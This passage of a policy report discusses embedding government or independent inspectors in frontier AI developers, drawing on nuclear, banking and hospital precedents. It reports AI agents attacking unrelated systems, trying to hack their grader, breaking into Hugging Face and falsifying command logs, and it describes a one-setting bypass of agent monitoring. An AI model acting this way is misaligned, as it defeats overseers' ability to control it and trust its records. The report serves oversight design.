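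SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Like an inspector, a whistleblower can tell the regulator about a fault the company has left out of its reports. But this works only if an employee notices the fault, recognises the danger and accepts the personal risk of reporting it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar publication rules and a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. That is a small penalty compared with losing access to a market, the threat that gave Indian drug factories a strong reason to prepare for inspections. New York and California can both seek fines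 for violations, but neither has inspectors who can order a company to change a model.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. They will be scheduled, so they will have the weaknesses of inspections announced in advance.

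### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the strongest powers of any public authority over frontier developers. Since August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company may have to provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, and hand over source code.

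The Commission can then require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, far more than under any American state law.

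Companies will know about these evaluations in advance, though. A request for access must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making one. Staff could use that time to change internal records and working practices. Advance notice matters little for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if the company has already released the model and the office can check that it received the same version.

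The EU has a power of surprise inspection, but it is meant for checking whether finished AI products follow the rules, not for watching models being trained. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office has the powers of a product-safety authority over an AI system, such as a chatbot, when the same company makes both the system and the model behind it. Those powers include unannounced inspections on company premises. They apply only within the EU, so officials couldn't use them to enter an office in San Francisco.

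The EU AI Act does not give the AI Office a permanent presence inside AI developers. The Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. It is therefore doubtful that the AI Office could demand to see a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

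## Who proposes embedding regulators or auditors in AI developers, and how would it work?

Most proposals for embedded oversight focus on the period before a company releases a model, which existing laws barely cover. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 drew attention to this gap. Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Apollo Research points out that the problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch.

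People who want regulators or auditors embedded in AI developers disagree about who should employ these outsiders and who should be able to stop the work if they find something dangerous.

### A government supervisor

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings, question employees at any level and ask for more information when something worried them.

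At first the supervisor would mostly watch. Companies would send regular reports on their activities and safety tests, and the supervisor could pass good practices from one company to another. If it found a serious risk, it could delay a model's release, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. It would also see unannounced models that the company was using internally.

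Wills thinks this suits AI because the technology changes quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. A detailed rule written today might soon be irrelevant, whereas a supervisor can learn first and intervene later. But a supervisor with that much discretion can be arbitrary, hold up useful products or defer to the companies. Wills acknowledges these drawbacks but argues that none is serious enough to justify rejecting the idea.

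The record of bank supervision gives reasons for both hope and concern about embedding supervisors in AI developers. Lenders took more risks after the Little Rock supervisors left, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had roughly the powers Wills wants and still didn't use them in time.

A more demanding version is called dedicated continuous supervision. Each company would have its own team of supervisors, who would continuously collect information, including routine data for software to check. The team would also meet the company's staff regularly and occasionally examine one subject in depth, for example by trying to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. It would usually start by reviewing how the company manages risk, and would test the models itself only if it had doubts.

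Supporters of this version think the team could do most of its work remotely. Nuclear inspectors have to walk around a plant because pumps and valves are physical objects, but an AI developer's work consists largely of code, messages and logs, which supervisors could read from elsewhere, as British bank supervisors mostly do. The main exception would be close examination of a model's weights, which is safer to do at the company than on a copy taken away.

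They are probably right that access to records matters more than a desk in the building. But being on site has some value, as the case of the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom showed. An engineer who is uneasy about a training run may find it easier to mention this to an inspector over lunch than to write to a regulator. Nobody has measured how much outsiders learn this way at an AI company.

Dedicated teams are expensive, which is why few industries have them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups, or 120 to 160 in total. Putting teams of that size in five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people. METR's team at Anthropic started with six.

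### Independent evaluators with the government behind them

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would give similarly close access to an independent organisation rather than to officials. A few of its people would sit in the company's offices, read its internal chat, look through its logs and ask executives for interviews. They would monitor the whole company, because companies make many of the riskiest decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test.

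Embedded inspectors would also investigate incidents. Leicht complains that evaluators developers invite in after an incident get six days, and then have to explain what they weren't allowed to do.

The evaluators could not stop anything themselves, but they would have a direct line to someone in government who could. Leicht gives several reasons for not sending officials instead. The US government has too few people with the right skills, and its departments are competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built up in one could go to waste if another wins. An independent organisation could work for whichever department ends up in charge. AI company staff also already know the evaluators, whereas they would stop posting in a chat channel if officials joined it.

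Finally, Leicht thinks that officials with deep access to private companies would give the state too much power, and he compares this to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms. An independent evaluator puts some distance between the company and the government.

The familiarity that makes staff willing to talk to evaluators may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. Leicht recognises this, but he expects the problem to shrink once the government requires evaluation, since a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next evaluation. The auditors in Gujarat support his view, because they became more truthful when the plants couldn't choose them. But friendships would remain after a change in the law, and Leicht calls this an open problem.

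He would prefer Congress to set this up, but he wrote before the November elections and doubted it would act in time. His fallback is for the White House to tell companies it wants the evaluators to have access. He expects them to agree because OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't want a lawsuit against the government before their stock market listings.

Informal pressure of this kind already seems to work. According to ARI (2026), an American policy group, by August the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it hadn't specified. But access granted after a phone call lasts only as long as the White House cares about it. Officials could also ignore what the evaluators told them, and the public might never find out.

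### Amodei's outline of a law

Amodei's September essay asked every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, went further and outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments by developers
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI
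- measures to pace the development of frontier AI as a whole.

Anthropic had asked for less in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have required each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. An evaluator with the right documents could do this without working inside the company.

Amodei suggests that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and that the government should be able to block risky training. An outsider who sees only public releases can't tell when such a wait began or whether the company is already using the new model. Amodei therefore describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

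*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, which also published Wills's essay, recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The evaluators would cover at least how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend.

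A quarterly report could easily come too late for a 60-day wait. If the wait begins on a random day in a 91-day quarter, the chance that the next report is more than 60 days away is

(91 - 60) / 91 ≈ 34 per cent.

So in about one case in three, the company could start using the new model before the next quarterly report came out. Even a report published during the first week of the wait might contain little about the new model. GovAI also recommends a clear procedure for evaluators to escalate concerns, which would matter more than the quarterly report when waits are this short.

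### Checking what companies claim

Evaluators with access to a whole company still need to decide what to examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that they start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. For example, if a company claims that its monitoring would catch a model secretly working against the company, evaluators could insert examples of such behaviour and count how many the monitoring flags.

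Apollo's project at OpenAI will also examine whether training itself gives models an incentive to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

With this approach, a false claim is a clear finding that the company can't easily dismiss as a difference of opinion. But a company can pass by claiming very little, so somebody else has to decide which claims it must be able to defend.

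A January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues proposes that private auditors check a developer's claims and compare its systems and practices with outside standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors would examine particular systems over a limited time. At the highest, they would run continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive them.

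These levels would let a reader see whether "audited" meant a week with some documents or a year inside the company. The White House accord would accept either. Only the highest level comes close to the work of a resident inspector.

### American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies

The most radical proposal, "Whole-Lab Inspection", has a different purpose, which is to verify an international agreement to slow AI development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes how the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's AI companies to check that both were complying. The proposal relies on human inspectors to answer a common objection, that such a deal would need monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet.

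The inspectors would work alongside company staff and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. AI companies already keep most of these records, and according to the article, most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search this material. They would check whether any of the jobs that used the most computing power were forbidden, such as research in which AI agents designed their successors on their own. They could also enforce limits on how long agents work without supervision.

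Inspectors can't visit a laboratory they don't know about. The proposed solution is to track advanced chips, because only a few companies make them. Inspectors would compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden data centres. This should work better for large projects than for small ones.

The more obvious objection is that each country would hand its trade secrets to its main rival. The article replies that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, spies and hackers, so inspection wouldn't change much. This seems too optimistic, because an inspector could legally read all the code, while a spy takes risks and usually gets only partial information. The loss might matter little while both countries followed the slowdown, but each would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed.

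The article cites the precedent of arms control, where American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code and training logs may learn exactly how to copy its methods, while counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build them.

The US and Chinese governments are a long way from anything like this. Amodei mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

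### The five main proposals compared

Dedicated continuous supervision appears under Wills, because the legal powers would be much the same.

| | Wills | Leicht | AI Frontiers | Brundage and colleagues | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors? | A government | Independent organisations | The US and China | Private auditors | Independent organisations |
| Who pays? | Probably the developers, through fees | Possibly government, by contract | Presumably the two governments | Probably the developer | Not settled |
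| Are they always there? | Constant access, desk optional | Yes | Yes | Only at the highest level | Yes |
| Can they look without notice? | Yes | Yes, already inside | Yes, already inside | Audits mostly scheduled | Yes, already inside |
| What can they see? | Documents, meetings, staff | Chat, logs, staff | Messages, code, logs, hardware | Confidential information, more at higher levels | Roughly what an employee can |
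| Who gets the report? | The supervisor | Government | Both governments | The company, with conclusions for outsiders | The public, with redactions at Anthropic |
| Who can stop work? | The supervisor | Government | Both governments | Only the company | Government, for risky training |

Wills would give one body the power both to inspect AI developers and to stop them. In Leicht's and Amodei's plans, evaluators have to persuade officials who haven't seen the evidence. That adds a step at which a warning can get lost, as the resident inspectors' information did at Davis-Besse.

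### Who should employ and pay the inspectors?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under financial auditing standards, someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

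Gyges wrote this in September, before METR was embedded at Anthropic. METR's first report puts a notice about Anthropic's redactions at the top, which an evaluator eager to please might have made less prominent. That counts in METR's favour, but it is only one report and doesn't change who controls the access.

A law like the one Amodei outlines could stop companies from sending evaluators away. It wouldn't remove the social ties, and it would probably worsen the staff shortage, because every frontier developer would need evaluators at once.

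Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. That is a good rule, but it is hard to satisfy while evaluators work on the company's equipment and need its permission to be there.

The government could instead do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this option in a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law. The blueprint assumes that a new industry of private assessors will develop where none exists. The institute points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

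But public employment isn't enough if the agency is weak. Under the same blueprint, the government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. For example, if CAISI could finish only four evaluations on time while companies submitted ten models, the other six could be released without a completed evaluation, and no one would have broken the rules. A company might even prefer to submit its model when CAISI was busy.

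Pressure can also come from an inspector's own agency, as it did in several of the bank cases. An administration that wanted American companies to move faster could discourage its inspectors from raising concerns, and one that disliked a company could send them to find fault with it. Leicht's independent evaluators would have some protection from this, provided the government wasn't their only source of income.

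Who pays evaluators and who employs them are separate questions, and the Gujarat experiment suggests a way to combine private expertise with public control. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each company's evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. The evaluator would then have less reason to please the company. The experiment also used random assignment, but that would make little difference for now because there are so few evaluators. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and that Apollo is moving towards it.

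### A self-regulatory body

Some people propose leaving inspections to the industry. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms belong to and that a federal agency oversees. AI companies would agree on minimum standards and use approved intermediaries to show that they met them.

Such a body could start without waiting for Congress and draw on the companies' own experts. Leicht reports that many observers expect it either never to happen or to be ineffective, because it would have little power to enforce its rules and members who don't take safety seriously would water them down. The small number of AI developers makes this more likely. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single firm has much influence, whereas one reluctant AI developer could make up a fifth of the membership.

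The Joint Commission also illustrates a risk of self-regulation, since the hospitals' trade association helped choose its board members. Leicht still thinks a self-regulatory body could reasonably oversee embedded evaluators if the government guided it. The body could decide which evaluators were qualified and what they should examine, and the evaluators would do the examining.

In another version, the government licenses several private verifiers, which compete for developers' business. Leicht says that a few states, most recently California, have adopted an approach based on these "independent verification organisations". In principle, competition keeps costs down and encourages better methods. But developers could leave a strict verifier, just as hospitals can leave a strict accreditor. A licensing body would have to check the verifiers' work regularly and be willing to revoke licences,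 or the most lenient verifier could win the most business.

### Insurers instead of auditors

If a law required developers to insure against the harm their models cause, insurers would send their own inspectors and charge risky companies more. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but insurers would have a reason to inspect honestly that ordinary auditors lack, because they would lose money on claims if they were too lenient.

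This depends on developers being liable for the harm. Amodei argues that a company shouldn't escape liability just because it complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei adds that liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety.

Insurance looks more useful for frequent, moderate harms than for the ones that worry most advocates of embedded oversight. In September, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An insurer whose policy covered $1 billion would bear only half a per cent of a $200 billion loss, so it would have good reason to prevent a billion-dollar accident but almost no additional reason to prevent one two hundred times worse. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for catastrophes of this kind.

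### Stronger internal audit

A company could instead give the job to an internal team that reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Such a team would always be on site with full access, and confidential information would stay inside the company. The White House accord already asks companies to have an internal team check their monitoring.

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their careers, and they may share its blind spots, as FirstEnergy's quality auditors did at Davis-Besse. An internal team probably works best alongside outsiders, who could read its reports, talk to its members privately and repeat some of its checks. Six evaluators can't watch a company with thousands of employees, but they may be able to tell whether its internal auditors are doing their job.

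### Would the rules favour the biggest companies?

Amodei runs one of the companies his law would cover, which makes some people suspicious. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from his rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slower AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before.

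The rules could favour large companies, partly because oversight has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If hosting evaluators and answering their questions cost a developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion but 4 per cent for one with $500 million, the threshold in California's law.

Lawmakers can exempt companies below a threshold, but they have to choose what to measure. A revenue threshold protects newcomers but misses a well-funded start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything. A threshold based on computing power, which Wills suggests, would cover that start-up, but its older rivals could bear the burden more easily.

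The speed limit could also protect whoever is ahead, because companies that are catching up would have to wait too. But a rule about much stronger models would apply first to the company with the strongest one, and its rivals could use the wait to close the gap. Whether the limit helped Anthropic would depend on the details and on who was leading when it began.

Amodei's other positions don't fit the accusation very well. He argues that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that ordinary liability should continue. A company that wanted lighter legal obligations would ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and limited its liability. His positions could still be partly tactical, since they make the plan more acceptable to critics.

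Even if Amodei's motives are mixed, that bears on who should run the oversight, not on whether it should exist. Karpf thinks an unrestrained race between a few companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He mainly asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and a company that invites its own evaluator and can dismiss it is still policing itself. A public supervisor, or evaluators chosen by a public body, would answer that objection better than the arrangements companies have made so far.

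### What Congress might do

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill's full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Leicht would use much of the bill's wording, made somewhat more precise, as the basis for a law on embedded evaluators.

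Amodei's outline is not a bill, and the initial reaction to it was mixed at best. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reaction to his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

The prospects have changed since Leicht wrote, because Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill to address the public's worries about AI, but could face resistance from the White House. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

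## Which features of nuclear and hospital inspection carry over to AI developers?

Frequent inspection and free access to records carry over well from nuclear plants to AI developers, because AI systems change much faster than reactors. Unannounced inspections help find only some kinds of fault. AI developers most lack settled requirements for inspectors to check.

### What an inspector could look at

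Most of a resident inspector's work at a reactor has an equivalent at an AI developer, though usually on a screen.

| At a reactor | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Read the operators' log | Read records of what AI agents did |
| Walk around the equipment | List the models and training runs that are using the company's chips |
| Observe a test or repair | Rerun a safety test, or try to get past a safeguard |
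| Read the plant's fault reports | Read incident reports and alerts from monitoring software |
| Watch operators at work | Sit in on the meeting that approves a model |
| Listen to workers' concerns | Talk to engineers |

Only the meetings and conversations depend much on being in the building. Bank supervisors have found the same. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, explain that the New York Fed put its teams in banks' offices to give them ready access to senior managers and internal systems. It had recently stopped doing so, as technology made the systems easier to reach remotely.

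Inspectors need access to live systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. GovAI reports that this software covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, so the agent's activity was no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who only read a description of the monitoring would probably have missed it.

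The NRC told Congress that its early residents could also retrieve documents without help. Outside investigators had less access at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating on site, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Inspectors who have to request each file see only what the company hands over, and their requests show the company what they suspect.

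The amount of material to examine is a bigger problem at an AI developer than at a reactor. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI reviewer could screen all of a company's code and report only possible breaches to human inspectors, without revealing trade secrets. The inspectors would have to check that the reviewer ran whenever it should have and that nobody had tricked it.

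AI agents may also alter the records that inspectors rely on, which a reactor's equipment can't do. OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. According to GovAI, this affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed, and roughly 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing. Inspectors therefore need some records that the agents can't edit, such as logs from separate network equipment.

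### What counts as a breach?

An NRC inspector who measures a leak can compare it with a set limit. A hospital surveyor can check whether anyone has inspected the sprinklers this year. At an AI developer, the closest thing to a rulebook is usually the safety framework the company wrote for itself.

These frameworks can be hard to violate. GovAI quotes Anthropic's policy, which has outsiders carry out evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible". A company that used no outside evaluators could argue that it had complied with either. By contrast, an inspector could easily check a rule requiring the company to run a named test on the final version of a model before staff use it.

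Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards, including the law and industry best practice. These would help because no single company controls what counts as best practice, but a handful of developers with the same weak habits could still set a low standard.

A precise rule may also require a poor test. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models become too capable for the tests, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. For now, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day.

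Settled standards have problems too, as the leak limit at Davis-Besse and the inconsistent state hospital surveys showed. AI inspectors don't have to wait for perfect standards, but their reports should separate breaches of a rule, which the company has to fix, from the inspectors' opinions that a rule is too weak, which are a matter for whoever sets the standards.

### Audits every year, models every few months

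Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. If a company releases models at that rate, the chance that an annual audit falls while a given model is its newest is

110 / 365 ≈ 30 per cent.

The other 70 per cent of models would be released and go out of date before the auditor returned. If audits were about 27 months apart, the Joint Commission's average interval between surveys, a company would release seven models between audits.

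Release dates also understate the problem. Leicht notes that a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised the public, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally.

Internal models may not have clear versions. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company can continuously retrain an internal model and connect it to new tools, because it has no customers who need a stable version. Neither California nor New York defines which changes require a company to update its quarterly summary of internal risks early. The EU's code of practice requires a company to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material.

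Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and to withdraw it automatically once those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might conclude that a company's monitoring works as long as agents use one particular programming tool. That conclusion would lapse the day the company introduced another tool.

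Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, assurance about security and monitoring systems more slowly, and assurance about governance, such as the board's oversight, most slowly. An annual audit could reasonably cover the board, but an inspector needs continuous access to know what the company's agents are allowed to do this week.

### What a company could change before the inspectors look

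In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about workplace inspections, the government argued that surprise matters only for some faults. An employer can't quickly hide a structural defect, but it can fix or disguise many smaller safety problems while an inspector is away. The table applies this distinction to an AI developer.

| Time needed | What staff could do | What surprise adds |
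|---|---|---|
| An hour | Switch on a monitor, remove an agent's permissions, move a discussion to a private chat | A lot, unless a protected log records how things were before |
| A week | Run a test they had skipped, clear a backlog of alerts, coach colleagues, backdate a report | A fair amount, unless other records give the true dates |
| Practically never | Alter a model that customers have already downloaded, or logs that an outsider has copied | Almost nothing |

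Staff can change software much faster than they can change a building. But computers automatically record most changes and when they happened, so the value of an unannounced inspection depends on who can edit those records.

A company could protect its logs by sending inspectors a hash of them every night. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The hash doesn't reveal what the logs contain. Staff could still switch on a monitor an hour before an inspection, but inspectors could detect if they had changed the logs to hide that it had been off all month. Hashes don't help if the logs were false when the company made them, as some of the transcripts at OpenAI were.

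GovAI also thinks that unannounced reviews may add little where the evidence is hard to manipulate, and would be awkward to arrange. The company may need time to vet the visitors, give them laptops and find someone to supervise them, and it might have to pause a training run. These difficulties mostly disappear if the inspectors already work there. An embedded evaluator with a pass and a laptop can surprise the company just by opening a different log, as long as the people responsible for that log can't see it happen.

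Unannounced inspections and hashes won't do much to reveal what employees say to each other. GovAI mentions that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. If an inspector is permanent, staff have plenty of time to learn which channels those are.

### How many inspectors would it take?

Suppose a regime covered six companies, as many as signed the White House accord.

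| Staffing model | People per company | Six companies |
|---|---|---|
| NRC minimum for resident inspectors | 2 | 12 |
| Federal Reserve teams at the eight largest banking groups, 2014 | 15–20 | 90–120 |
| New York Fed teams in 2014, including risk specialists | about 21 | about 126 |

The New York Fed's figure comes from Eisenbach and colleagues, who used records of hours worked. On average, a large firm had 12 people on its own team, plus the equivalent of 9 specialists in particular risks. The teams ranged from 8 to 21 people, not counting the specialists.

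Twelve people would be fewer than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. In addition to the resident inspectors' work, its regional specialists made 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, according to an archived 2012 version of its *Reactor Inspection Basics*. Two generalists at an AI developer would need similar help with subjects such as biological weapons or computer security.

METR has six evaluators embedded at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would require about eight to ten times as many, and Nguyen and colleagues expect skilled people to be the scarcest resource.

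Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for the companies. Even at $1 million a year each, a deliberately high guess, 120 evaluators would cost $120 million a year, less than the $200 million or more that Anthropic alone expects to invest annually in evaluation capacity. A government would find it harder to compete for staff. Nguyen and colleagues propose paying for people's studies in return for a period of public service, as American intelligence agencies do because the private sector pays more. But students who start next year won't be ready to work as inspectors for several years.

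The NRC can recruit inspectors more easily than an AI inspectorate could. Some of its resident inspectors come from the Navy's nuclear programme, others from the industry or straight from university, and all must satisfy a qualification board of at least three people. AI has no equivalent of the Navy to recruit from, and many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained work for the companies that need inspecting. A rule against hiring anyone with connections to those companies would therefore exclude much of the field. GovAI prefers to have evaluators disclose their connections and manage the conflicts.

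A small team can still be useful. One person found several flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, though that work covered only part of one safeguard. An inspection programme could sensibly start with a few people at each company and a shared reserve of specialists to send to incidents. The inspectors would also need a computing budget, given what it cost to analyse the OpenAI incident.

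### Keeping secrets safe

Inspectors at a nuclear plant also see confidential material, but a competitor gains little from learning that a pump has a worn bearing. At an AI developer, a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself, and a rival that learned how the company trained the model might save months of work.

To give evaluators remote access, the company has to issue credentials that work over the internet, and someone could steal them. GovAI therefore sees better security as one of the main reasons to bring evaluators on site, where they can use the company's own machines in a supervised room.

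Other fields already let outsiders examine confidential material under restrictions. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable room and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may read a rival's source code on a secured computer, but they can't take copies away and every session goes into a log. Brundage and colleagues write that a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

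Having inspectors work on company premises protects model weights better than it protects ideas. An inspector can't memorise billions of numbers, but could easily remember a clever training method or overhear staff discussing one. The best protection is to leave such methods out of the inspection when they aren't relevant. For example, an inspector checking whether a monitor catches dangerous behaviour needs the monitor and the records of what agents did, but seldom needs to know how the next model will be trained.

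The company has good reason to monitor what evaluators do on its machines, because it needs to notice if one of them starts copying files. But managers could then see what the evaluators are investigating. As a compromise, a small security team could keep the record of evaluators' activity and withhold it from the managers under inspection unless there was evidence of theft.

Secrets also make rotation harder, because an inspector who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic takes knowledge of a direct competitor along. A gap between postings would reduce that risk and increase the number of people needed. Senior supervisors at the New York Fed stay with one large firm for an average of 2.3 years. If AI inspectors did the same and spent a year away from all developers between postings, filling 120 posts would take

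120 × (2.3 + 1) / 2.3 ≈ 172 people.

They could spend that year on useful work, such as reviewing the findings of colleagues who are still embedded, with the secret details removed.

A single agency that inspects every developer can compare them, but it also gives spies a single target. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every frontier developer's unreleased models would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. The agency could limit the damage from a breach by leaving weights and raw logs at the companies and holding only its findings centrally, though those findings would still include unfixed weaknesses that spies could exploit.

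### When inspectors need a warrant

In the United States, METR doesn't need a warrant to work at Anthropic, because Anthropic agreed to let it in. A government inspector who arrives unannounced may need one if the company refuses entry, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches of business premises as well as homes.

The *Barlow's* case began in September 1975, when a federal safety inspector visited a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector into the working area without a warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to refuse.

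But the Court made these warrants fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't have to show that a firm has probably broken the rules, only that it chose the firm under reasonable standards for inspections. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so an inspector who has been turned away can come back without further notice. The first visit still alerts the firm, though, and an hour may be enough to change a software setting. An agency that needs complete surprise should get the warrant before its first visit.

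The U.S. Supreme Court recognised an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries such as liquor and firearms, where businesses know from the start that inspectors may come. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed inspections of mines and quarries without a warrant. Stone quarries didn't have a long history of regulation, but the Court held that the exception depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, not how old it is.

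In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a yard that dismantled cars and set three conditions for such schemes. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the scheme. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what inspectors may search.

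The exception has looked narrower since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down five to four because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries, and that running a hotel poses no comparable risk to the public. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, also reads the decision as restricting the earlier cases.

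AI development probably isn't closely regulated today, since American law asks frontier developers for little more than reports. A statute with licences, detailed safety rules and regular inspections could change that under *Dewey*, and advanced AI poses a more obvious public danger than a hotel. But Congress would be taking a gamble if it relied on the exception. A safer statute would work even if the courts insisted on warrants, and would provide

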